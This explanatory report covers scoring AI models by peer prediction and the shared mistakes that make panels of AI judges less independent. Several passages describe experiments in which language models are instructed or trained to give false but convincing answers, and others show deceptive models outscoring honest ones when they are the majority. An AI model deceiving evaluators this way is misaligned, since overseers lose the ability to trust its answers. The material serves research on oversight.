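In the last row, the source and the target may well have given the same answer, but the source earns almost nothing because the expert already expected the target's answer. A participant's final score is its average score as a source across all the other participants and experts.

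If the expert's probabilities are accurate, the average score over many questions is the mutual information between the two participants' answers, which measures how much one answer helps predict the other. Like kappa, it is zero when the answers are unrelated. Two reviewers who each pass 90% of answers and agree on 84%, for a kappa of 0.11, would average only 0.005, while two with identical verdicts and the same pass rate would average 0.325.

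Unlike kappa, the method also works on free-form text, because a language model can assign a probability to any sequence of words. Qiu and colleagues present the source and target to the expert as two students, Alice and Bob. They show it three earlier questions with both students' answers, then the new question with Alice's answer, and ask for Bob's. They measure the probability the expert assigns to Bob's real answer, then subtract the result of the same measurement with Alice's answers removed.

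The answers usually contain 300 to 1,000 words of reasoning, so the score depends much more on the reasoning than on the conclusion. Scoring two participant models with 8 billion parameters on 37,000 questions, using one expert model with 7 billion, takes 20 to 80 hours on a graphics processor. An ordinary AI judge of the same size takes 10 to 30 hours to assess one such participant.

*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) uses a related measure, the mutual information between responses, to separate pairs of faithful responses from pairs in which one response is problematic. The measure reached 0.64 to 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

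### What the two theorems promise

Qiu and colleagues' first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share a prior, meaning they have the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. Each participant has a private answer, which it can report honestly or change. Under the theorem, honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium, so no participant can expect to gain by being the only one to change its strategy.

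The proof uses the fact from information theory that altering an answer without learning anything new cannot make it more informative about somebody else's answer. For the same reason, no other equilibrium gives participants a higher score than the honest one. The theorem also states this for experts, but the proof covers only participants, and the claim is false for experts. If every participant always gives the same answer, an expert can predict it perfectly and earn the highest possible score. This doesn't affect the experiments, which don't train the experts.

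Models with different training data won't share a prior. The second theorem therefore allows their beliefs to differ, as long as the participants' and experts' priors are independent draws from the same population and the pool is large. Honest reporting is then approximately an equilibrium: with probability 1 − δ, no participant can gain more than ε by lying. The theorem requires the number of participants and the number of experts each to be at least

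$$16\,r\,\ln\!\left(r + \frac{N}{\delta}\right), \qquad r = \frac{I_0+L_0}{\epsilon}$$

Here $I_0$ limits how strongly two participants' answers can be related, $L_0$ limits how far two priors can disagree about the probability of an answer, and $N$ is the number of possible answers. Suppose $I_0$ and $L_0$ are both 1, which lets two priors differ by a factor of about 2.7. For questions with four options, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 1,500 participants and 1,500 experts. For free text of up to about 1,000 characters, it gives about 1.6 million of each. These numbers are sufficient, not minimums, so smaller pools may work. But most of the experiments used a handful of participants and one expert, so their results don't follow from this theorem.

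In both theorems, a model is "honest" if it reports the answer it holds, even if that answer is false. The theorems therefore guarantee a reward for honestly reporting a false answer.

Participants also may not reach the honest equilibrium, because a method can have several equilibria. Schoenebeck and Yu point out that the 2004 method has some that pay more than honesty, in which everybody submits the same high-paying report without looking at the product.

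Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested whether people find these equilibria in *Trick or Treat*, an online game. Each player secretly received either M&M's or gummy bears from a house that gave out the two candies in known proportions. Players then reported which candy they had, and a peer-prediction formula set their pay. In the first version, groups of three played 20 rounds. Each player would earn an average of $0.91 per round if everyone reported honestly, but $1.50 if everyone reported M&M's.

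The players could not talk to each other, but the share of groups in which everybody always reported M&M's rose from 8% to about 46%. Only about 5% of groups ended up honest. In another version, which paid only $0.15 for uniform reports and $0.50 for honesty, hardly any groups settled on uniform reports, but none settled on honesty either. The incentive scheme had given people a reason to experiment with lying. When the researchers instead paid a flat $0.90 per round to people who played alone, two thirds were honest throughout.

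The newer score removes the most obvious of these equilibria. If every participant always gives the same answer, nobody's answer improves a prediction, and everybody scores zero. Participants can still swap labels, for example by answering "yes" whenever they mean "no". Swapped answers are just as informative, and Schoenebeck and Yu prove that they earn exactly the same score as honest ones. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) trains models with a different measure of information and has the same limitation. Relabelling is an unlikely strategy for models that answer in ordinary English.

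A more realistic danger is that evaluators all rely on a cue that everybody can see. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) considers students who grade each other's essays. Careful reading takes time, but a student can see an essay's length at a glance. If all the students grade by length, their grades vary from essay to essay and predict each other almost perfectly, so a scoring rule that rewards informative reports gives them high scores. Careful readers sometimes disagree about quality, so they could score lower.

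Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that this problem affects every scheme that relies only on participants' reports, without prior information about how those reports should be distributed. No such scheme can guarantee that honest reports of quality earn the highest reward, because it can't distinguish quality from another feature that all the participants notice. In their words, "agents can only be rewarded for coordination, not for accuracy". Qiu and colleagues' theorems avoid this result by assuming that each participant's only private information is its answer, but AI judges that share a preference for long answers have a second piece of private information.

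### Training a model to be truthful again

Qiu and colleagues tested their method on 37,079 questions in 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine, law and philosophy. The questions came from existing tests with known answers, which the researchers used only to check the results.

In the first experiment, Qiu and colleagues tried to repair a damaged model. They made it by training Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Separately, they had four copies of Llama-3.1-8B answer the questions, with one instructed to give false but convincing answers. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, which has about a sixtieth as many parameters as Llama-3.1-8B. For each question, the researchers paired the answers with the highest and lowest peer-prediction scores. They then trained the damaged model on 120,000 of these pairs to prefer the higher-scoring answer.

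This training restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the small expert could not have answered many of these questions itself. It also worked better than training on the verdicts of an ordinary AI judge, even when that judge had 7 billion parameters. But three of the four participants were honest, and all four were copies of one model, so an answer that resembled the others was usually honest. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when most participants are wrong.

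In a second experiment, Qiu and colleagues used the scores to rank models. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters answered the questions, with the 7-billion-parameter Mistral-7B as the expert. Larger models tended to score higher. The correlation between a model's average score in a domain and its accuracy there was 0.50 overall, but it varied greatly by subject:

| Subject | Correlation between score and accuracy |
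|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| All science and technical subjects | 0.66 |
| All other subjects | 0.33 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

In general knowledge, higher scores went with lower accuracy. The figures for single subjects are uncertain because each subject seems to have only three data points, one per model. The difference between technical and other subjects is more reliable because it is based on more than 100 data points in each group.

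Qiu and colleagues suspect that models' priors differ less in technical subjects, which would come closer to meeting the theorems' conditions. Another possible reason is that a written math solution gives the expert many intermediate steps that a second correct solution will probably share. An answer to a factual question contains less reasoning, and a popular misconception can be as useful as the correct fact for predicting another model's answer.

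### Better results with weaker experts

An ordinary AI judge usually does better if it is more capable, because it has to recognise a good answer. Qiu and colleagues found that peer prediction instead works better with less capable experts. They ran the same model twice, once with instructions to answer honestly and once with instructions to deceive, and measured how well the scores identified the honest version. The participants had between 2 and 27 billion parameters, and the experts between 135 million and 7 billion.

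The scores identified honesty better as the size gap between participants and expert grew, and they still worked when the participants were more than 100 times as large as the expert. Ordinary judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size.

Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror and the source to an informant. A juror who can work out the facts alone learns little from the informant, but one who can't must rely on the informant, so good information helps more and false information does more harm. The score table shows the same effect, since the source can't get much reward when the expert already gives the target's answer a probability of 0.90.

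Adding experts also helped, especially when the smaller ones counted more. Results were best when weights were inversely proportional to size, so an expert with 0.5 billion parameters counted 14 times as much as one with 7 billion. By contrast, systems such as PRE give the most weight to the judges that perform best on an exam.

The pattern has exceptions. In another experiment, one honest and one deceptive copy of Qwen2.5-7B answered each question. The honest copy scored higher on 80% of questions when the expert had 0.5 billion parameters and on 77% when it had 1.5 billion. The figure fell to 44%, worse than chance, with a 3-billion-parameter expert, but was 74% with Qwen2.5-7B itself as the expert. This supports Qiu and colleagues' advice to try several experts on questions with known answers before relying on one.

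The theory also can't explain why the method works with only two participants. By Bayes' rule, if seeing the first answer doubles the probability of the second, seeing the second doubles the probability of the first. An expert with accurate probabilities would therefore give both participants the same score for predicting each other, even if one of them always lied. The honest copy's advantage must come from errors in small language models' estimates of these probabilities. For instance, honest answers may be easier for these models to learn from than deceptive ones. The advantage is useful if it holds for other models, but no theorem guarantees it.

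Recognising honesty is also easier than recognising correctness, because an honest model can be wrong. Qiu and colleagues compared the scores of individual answers with whether those answers were correct, for four participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters:

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction: correlation with correctness | Ordinary judge: correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|
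| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction did better than the ordinary judge with the three smallest models but worse with the three largest. With the largest expert, it gave wrong answers higher scores on average than correct ones.

Qiu and colleagues attribute the low correlations to comparing a continuous score with a right-or-wrong label. This comparison lowers a correlation somewhat, but a normally distributed score that perfectly separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers would still reach 0.80. The comparison also can't turn a positive correlation negative. The scores are therefore weak evidence that a single answer is correct, even with the best expert.

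### When most participants give false answers

The theorems cover the case where one participant lies and the others are honest. To see what happens when several lie, Qiu and colleagues instructed one, two or three of four Llama-3.1-8B participants to deceive.

With Mistral-7B as the expert, a single deceptive participant among the four scored lower than the honest ones. When two or three were deceptive, they scored higher than the honest ones.

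The pairings explain why this can happen. If three participants lie, each liar forms two pairs with other liars and one with the honest participant, who is paired only with liars. With accurate probabilities, the liars outscore the honest participant whenever two liars' answers predict each other better than a liar's and the honest participant's do. The liars don't need to coordinate, because a shared way of answering is enough. These participants never communicated, and had only the same underlying model and the same instruction in common. EigenBench's secret-word test, by contrast, gave models an explicit reason to favour each other.

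With SmolLM-360M as the expert, a model about a twentieth of Mistral-7B's size, the honest participants still scored higher when two of the four participants were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were.

Qiu and colleagues also used the small expert to test what each participant would have scored if it alone had switched to deception. Overall, honesty scored higher than deception, whether one, two or three of the participants were deceptive. This comparison matters for training, where a model learns from the difference in score between its own possible answers. Ranking models against each other depends on their actual scores, which did not always favour honesty.

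All the participants in these runs were copies of one model, so the method might only have measured which answers resembled each other. Qiu and colleagues checked this with three model families, using an honest and a deceptive version each of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2 9B, so the honest participants were not in the majority. Weaker experts again identified honesty better than stronger ones. The same trend appeared with MisleadLM, a model that learned to mislead people during ordinary training on human feedback, without being instructed to.

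These checks make it unlikely that the method merely finds the majority or recognises copies of a model. But in all of them, the false answers came from models that were trying to mislead or had learned to. Different models can tell many different lies about the same question, and those lies may not predict each other well, whereas models that share a misconception honestly give the same wrong answer.

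An invented example shows how much that can matter. Three models answer yes-or-no questions, and both answers are equally common. A and B always give the same answer and are right 70% of the time. C is right 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of theirs.

- A and B predict each other perfectly. Each raises the probability of the other's answer from 0.5 to 1, for a score of ln 2 = 0.69.
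- C agrees with each of them on 66% of questions. The average score for each of these pairs is 0.66 × ln(0.66/0.5) + 0.34 × ln(0.34/0.5) = 0.05.

A and B each average 0.37, and C, the most accurate model, averages 0.05. Every model reported honestly and the expert's probabilities were accurate, so the first theorem applies. Honest reporting is an equilibrium here, but the scores still rank the models in the wrong order.

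A shared mistake can even score higher than a shared correct answer if the mistake is rare. Suppose the expert gives the target's unusual wrong answer a probability of 0.05, and the source's identical mistake raises this to 0.50. The source scores ln 10 = 2.30. If the target instead gives the expected correct answer, and a correct source raises its probability from 0.80 to 0.95, the source scores 0.17. Correcting for chance makes the score useful against lazy agreement, but it also treats an unusual error that two models share as valuable information.

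A weaker expert would probably not help. It relies more on what the source wrote, and when the source shares the target's misconception, the source's answer is a very good predictor of the target's. None of Qiu and colleagues' experiments isolates this case by having honest participants share a known false belief.

Mutual predictability can still produce good labels if a model's beliefs are mostly right. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for labels that are logically consistent and that a model can predict from each other. The researchers used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels, and the assistant performed about as well as a version trained with human supervision. However, a false belief that fits the model's other beliefs would also pass this test.

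Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown propose rewarding accuracy by comparing students' grades with a trusted evaluator's instead of with each other's. The evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, grades a random sample of the essays. Students get a larger reward for agreeing with the trusted grade on those essays and a fixed reward for the rest. A habit the students share, such as grading by length, therefore brings no extra reward unless the teaching assistant has it too.

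Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that all the applicable peer-prediction schemes they knew of need more trusted grades than the simple scheme to make honesty the equilibrium with the highest reward. The proof predates the mechanism that Qiu and colleagues adapted, so it doesn't show how many human labels the newer method would need. For AI judges, the trusted grades would come from humans. Even a small set would show that A and B are less accurate than C in the example above, because A and B are wrong on 30% of questions and C on 10%.

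## Why different models make the same mistakes

Peer prediction ranked the most accurate model last in that example because the other two models shared all their mistakes. Real models share fewer mistakes, but still far more than chance would produce, even when rival companies built them. This overlap could help explain why the AI meta-reviewers in the Nature-family study agreed with each other more than with scientists, and why a panel of nine judges can provide only about as much information as two independent judges.

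### How often two models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often they picked the same wrong option. They left out questions that either model got right because two good models agree on most questions simply by being right.

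Each Helm question has three wrong options, so if models erred at random, two that both got a question wrong would pick the same wrong answer a third of the time. The average pair did so 60% of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have nine wrong options, the average pair did so 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% expected by chance. All the pairs on Hugging Face and 97.5% of those on Helm picked the same wrong answer more often than chance.

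Some pairs of models made almost identical mistakes. Google's Text-Unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, both missed about 22% of the Helm questions and chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models are related.

They then estimated how much different features add to a pair's match rate, with the other features held constant:

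| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

On Helm, two accurate models from different companies share more of their wrong answers than two average models from the same company. On Hugging Face, a shared developer or architecture matters slightly more than accuracy.

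### A similarity score that corrects for accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity over all questions, including those the models got right. Their score, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement or CAPA, has the same form as Cohen's kappa:

$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

Here $c_{obs}$ is the average probability that the two models pick the same option. If the models report a probability for each option, the calculation multiplies their two probabilities for each option and adds the products, so the result also depends on how confident the models are.

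Kappa's correction for chance depends on how often each rater uses each label, which means little when the order of the options is arbitrary, so CAPA bases it on accuracy. If the models put average probabilities of $a_1$ and $a_2$ on the correct option, and every question has m options, then

$$c_{exp} = a_1 a_2 + \frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{m-1}$$

The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both pick the same wrong option.

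Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly, so $c_{exp}$ is 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653. Both are right on 70 questions and both are wrong on 10. If they choose the same wrong option on six of those ten, they agree on 76 questions and CAPA is 0.31. If they choose different wrong options on all ten, CAPA falls to 0.13. Error consistency, an older measure, is 0.38 in both cases because it ignores which wrong option each model chose.

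CAPA requires an answer key because its formula uses the models' accuracy, so nobody can calculate it directly for the unlabelled work that panels usually judge.

### Judges give higher marks to similar models

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult test covering 14 subjects. The judges decided whether each answer was right without seeing the answer key. The models also answered the same questions in multiple-choice form, and the researchers used those answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge.

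One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, passed 71% of the answers by Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Some of these higher marks are deserved, because a model that resembles an accurate judge is likely to be accurate too. With accuracy held constant, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and were still statistically significant for all nine judges.

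Choosing a judge from another company therefore doesn't guarantee fair marks. Goel and colleagues compare judges that favor similar models to recruiters who prefer candidates like themselves, but the effect can arise without any preference, because a judge that has learned a false claim as fact will pass answers that repeat it.

Kim and colleagues studied this mechanism using a simple judge that passes an answer only if it matches the judge's own. Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 four-option questions and the model it marks is right on 60. Both are right on 55, so the judge wrongly fails the model's other 5 correct answers. Both are wrong on 15. If their wrong answers match a third of the time, as expected by chance, the judge wrongly passes 5 answers and the model still scores 60. If they match 60% of the time, the judge wrongly passes 9 and the model scores 64.

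A judge underrates a model that is more accurate than itself. If the model answers 90 questions correctly, and the judge also gets 76 of those right, the judge fails 14 correct answers and passes at most 6 wrong ones, so the model scores at most 82. Kim and colleagues found that judges on HELM overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

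Kim and colleagues also had 20 models score 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. When they subtracted a human's scores from the models', the differences for a typical pair of models had a correlation of about 0.65. This figure probably overstates how much the models' errors overlap, because the same human score goes into both differences. If the human was too harsh on one résumé, both models appear too generous.

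In a simulated job market, 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers ranked applicants at random, 0.3% would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. But 20 perfect screeners filling the same job would all choose the same quarter and exclude the other 75%, so exclusion alone is not evidence of error.

Another simulation used the human scores as the standard. Employers hired the best applicants when they used the newest models from five companies. Those models' scores were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models, but their accuracy outweighed the lack of diversity. Among the options that used AI, employers did worst when they all relied on a single model.

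### Capability and the models of 2026

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its band. CAPA rose with accuracy on both tests. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend.

Better models could share more wrong answers simply because they can rule out more of the wrong options, even if they are no more alike in other ways. For example, weak models might guess among three wrong options, while strong models rule out two of them and choose the third. Two strong models would then give the same answer whenever both were wrong, even if their developers had nothing in common. Both CAPA and Kim and colleagues' measure would count this as greater similarity, because both assume that chance errors spread evenly over the wrong options. Kim and colleagues acknowledge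 this limitation. The effect on a panel is the same whatever the cause, because its members still make the same mistake.

Newer models also agree with each other more, according to *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026). Agreement above the study's baseline was 0.056 for pairs of 2024 models and 0.178 for pairs of 2026 models. The 2026 models were mostly closed and included more leading models, so the study cannot separate the effect of age from that of size or developer. Among leading models alone, agreement above the baseline rose from 0.104 in 2025 to 0.222 in 2026, but each of these figures comes from ten pairs or fewer.

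In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that errors were only slightly less correlated between models from different companies. On a mixture of four tests, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.53 within a company's model family and 0.46 across families. On MMLU-Pro, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38.

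Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why even a larger drop in correlation may not help much. If two models have error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, then

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The rate at which two models err together is the overlap that independent errors would produce plus the extra overlap from correlation. If both models are wrong 20% of the time and the correlation between their errors is 0.36, they err together on 9.8% of items. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%.

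Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims using probes, simple classifiers that infer a model's verdict from its internal activity instead of its written answer. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share of false claims that both accepted rose slightly.

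The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' written answers (0.28 against 0.25). This suggests the models' shared mistakes don't come only from how they phrase or format an answer. However, the probes learned from labelled claims, and similar training could have made their errors more alike.

### Overlapping training data

Large developers all train their models on text from the public web, so a falsehood that many websites repeat can reach every model. Most of the evidence that this causes shared mistakes is correlational. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) compared how four models from different developers described writing systems, and found that the models' descriptions departed from the data in the same directions. The study attributes this to web text, which it considers the one thing the models have in common. But models also resemble each other in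 their design and later training, and the comparison cannot rule these out as causes.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. It suggests web data, preference training and similar architecture as causes, but tests none of them. The correlations also reflect chance in how events turned out. If three perfect forecasters give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, all three have the same large "error", although none made a mistake.

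Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, varied the training data directly. They trained small classifiers to make different predictions about the same people, such as whether a person has a job or health insurance. In one condition, all the classifiers learned from the same sample of people. In the other, each learned from a separate sample of the same population. The researchers then compared how often all the classifiers failed the same person with how often independent errors would have done so:

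$$H = \frac{\text{share of people whom every classifier fails}}{\text{product of the classifiers' error rates}}$$

If three classifiers are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, all three would be wrong about 0.8% of people. If all three are wrong about 1.6%, H, the ratio of the observed rate to the expected rate, is 2.

H was generally higher when the classifiers shared a sample, although their individual error rates were almost the same in both conditions. This is experimental evidence that shared data can cause shared failures, but the effect was not consistent. In some comparisons the two conditions gave similar results, and in others separate samples gave more shared failures.

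The gap also closed as the samples grew, because large samples from one population contain much the same patterns. The classifiers were far simpler than language models and worked with tables instead of text, but if the result carries over, two companies that collected entirely separate web pages could still train models that make similar mistakes, as long as both collections were typical of the web.

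*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect different models to make the same mistakes. It argues that a model of any architecture makes errors because it learns to imitate the distribution of its training text. The argument concerns single models and doesn't prove that two models will make the same error. But it is consistent with a preliminary finding by Goel and colleagues that using Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer, may not be enough to make models more diverse.

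### Shared base models and training on other models' outputs

Many developers build on an existing model instead of starting from scratch, which may add to shared mistakes. Kim and colleagues' figure of 7.6 extra points for a shared architecture supports this, though the evidence is correlational. However, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates and found no clear difference between models of the same family and others.

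Bommasani and colleagues got mixed results from their experiments on shared base models. They trained classifiers to recognise earrings and necklaces in photos, some built on the image model CLIP and others trained from scratch. The classifiers trained from scratch failed on the same photos more often than those that shared CLIP, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suggest that the classifiers trained from scratch picked up quirks of one small photo collection, while CLIP had already learned from a much larger one.

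Text classifiers built on the language model RoBERTa shared more failures when developers left the base model unchanged than when they adjusted it. How developers adapt the same base model can therefore affect how many mistakes the resulting models share.

Developers also train models on text that other models wrote, a practice called distillation, which could copy one model's mistakes into another. The claim that this causes shared errors is mostly conjecture. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, list distillation among the likely reasons why models from 20 providers differ so little, but present this as an intuition. Distillation or an undisclosed common base model could explain the match between Text-Unicorn and Palmyra. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one with another model's outputs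 and one without, and check whether the first copy shares more of the other model's errors.

### Preference training and answering habits

After a model learns from web text, developers train it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with capability among instruction-tuned models than among others. This finding is correlational, and the two groups may differ in other ways, such as how reliably they handle multiple-choice questions.

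Models may also share habits unrelated to a question's content. Ding tested for this by changing the order of the options on 48 graduate-level science questions, and found that GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, GPT-4.1 mini, chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever answer was there. If all models avoided D, they would make some of the same mistakes for that reason alone.

Habits such as favoring certain option letters probably explain only a small part of the overlap in models' errors. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) rotated the order of the answer options for 24 models. Apart from differences in overall skill, the largest pattern in their errors followed the option letters rather than the content of the answers. But this pattern depended on one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and only a weaker pattern remained without that model.

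A tendency to say yes can have a larger effect. Two models that each accept 60% of false claims must both accept at least 20% of them, because the two shares add up to 120%. Gorbett and colleagues found that some such overlap was unavoidable in just over half of their comparisons of written answers. AI judges that pass too much work will share mistakes for the same reason. None of these experiments shows whether preference training creates these habits, because none compares the same model before and after that training.

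### Flawed questions and tempting wrong answers

Some apparent mistakes are errors in the answer key. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 questions and found six that all four got wrong. On one of these, the key was B and every model answered D. Ding suspects that a minority of the questions are ambiguous or mislabelled. If so, the models' agreement may be evidence against the key.

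Mistakes in the answer key were not the main problem in the test of numerical estimates. An audit flagged 5.5% of the key's answers as possible errors, and removing them changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%. The models' errors on individual questions still correlated at about 0.65 on measures that limit the influence of extreme values.

Models may also choose the same wrong answer because it looks right, even when the answer key is correct. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on Colombian law and found that those that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The study attributes many of these errors to attractive wrong options but does not test that explanation.

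If questions were only difficult, the models' wrong answers would be spread across the options. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 MMLU-Pro questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had chosen at random, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular wrong answer. The actual share ranged from about that level to 100%, so some questions seem to have been merely too hard, while others led every model to the same mistake.

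When Tieman and Markou compared 38 models on ten tests, they accounted for some wrong answers being more tempting than others. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question match, and counted only matches above that rate. This method identifies pairs whose mistakes match more often than usual, but it can't distinguish a tempting answer from a falsehood that all 38 models learned from the web, because both raise the estimated rate.

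They also looked for models that might fail differently by comparing their replies to ordinary chat prompts. Two replies share structure if they compress to a smaller size together than separately. Pairs of models whose replies shared less structure also shared fewer wrong answers, though the link was modest (a correlation of −0.22 after controlling for capability and similarity of meaning). Panels of five models chosen for this diversity gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other equally capable panels.

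Models can fail on the same questions even without seeing multiple-choice options. Chen asked graduate-level science questions without options, and on 12.7% of them, every model tested was wrong. Visible wrong options can't have caused these errors, but the models may have failed in different ways, because Chen's figure counts any wrong answer.

### When a model agrees with itself

Many systems ask one model the same question several times and treat a repeated answer as more reliable. Ding's July 2026 study found only a weak link between how often a model repeated an answer and whether it was correct. The study used 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. The correlation between the share of answers that matched the most common one and whether the most common answer was correct ranged from 0.20 to 0.59.

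GPT-4.1, the largest model in the study, was also the most consistent on science questions:

| | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer correct | 52% | 48% |
| Results with at least 80% agreement | 62% | 77% |
| Of those, wrong | 36% | 48% |

GPT-4.1 repeated itself more often than the smaller model without being right more often, so its consistency was less informative. Ding calls it a frontier model, but it dates from April 2025. A smaller check on Claude Opus 4.7 had a similar result. Agreement reached 80% on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong.

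Averaging a model's repeated answers removes the random variation between them, but not the errors the model makes every time. The test of numerical estimates separated these two kinds of error. The random errors in two estimates from the same model were almost uncorrelated, so averaging many estimates would remove them. The model's average error would remain, and this error correlated strongly with other models' errors.

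On MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level medical questions, *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) found that eight sampled answers were unanimous on 29% of the questions, and 79% of those unanimous answers were wrong. Telling the model to argue against its answer overturned none of 746 unanimous answers. Across three medical tests, however, showing it counter-evidence from retrieved documents overturned 14% to 26.5% of the wrong answers and only 3.3% to 5.5% of the correct ones.

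Agreement between different models is usually better evidence than a model's agreement with itself. *Too Consistent to Detect* found that the errors a model repeats consistently do not become less common in larger models, but often differ between models. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared ways of choosing among twelve answers by Qwen3-235B to each question. Choosing by agreement across models beat choosing Qwen's own most common answer on all seven tests, by 0.5 to 20 percentage points. The study attributes the gain to the models' less correlated errors.

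Ding's comparison of GPT-4.1 with the Claude models shows that errors can be less correlated without being independent. The table covers science questions that both models in a pair got wrong. The chance figures account for each model's tendency to favour certain answer letters.

| GPT-4.1 compared with | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
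| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

These numbers are small, and the result for Opus could be due to chance. But when the models gave the same wrong answer to a question, each also tended to repeat it when asked again, with average self-agreement of about 85% for GPT-4.1 and 78% for Claude. A panel that accepted only answers that its models repeated and agreed on would still accept many of these mistakes.

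## How much a nine-judge panel is worth

The more mistakes judges share, the less useful an extra judge is. Kohli measured this loss by having nine models from seven developers answer questions that 100 people had already answered, then comparing the panel's results with what nine independent judges would have achieved.

### The questions and the judges

Most of the questions test natural language inference, the ability to work out what follows from a text. In two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads a short text and a statement and decides whether the text implies the statement, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, the judge reads the beginning and end of a story and picks the more likely of two explanations for what happened in between.

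The human labels come from *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020), for which 100 crowd workers labeled every item. Kohli took 1,000 items from each dataset, split equally among those that people found clear, less clear and divisive. The label that most people chose counted as correct. The judges also compared 1,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a preference test with fixed correct choices.

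The panel consisted of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Llama 4 models, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. On MNLI, their error rates ranged from 28% to 36%.

### From correlated errors to an effective number

For each judge, Kohli made an error vector, a list with a 1 for every item the judge got wrong and a 0 for every item it got right. The correlation r between two judges' error vectors is 0 if their errors overlap only as often as expected by chance, and 1 if they err on exactly the same items. Gorbett and colleagues used this correlation to calculate how often two models err together. On MNLI, r averaged 0.391 over the 36 pairs of judges. At that level, two judges that each get 32% of items wrong are both wrong on about 19% of items, compared with 10% if their errors were independent.

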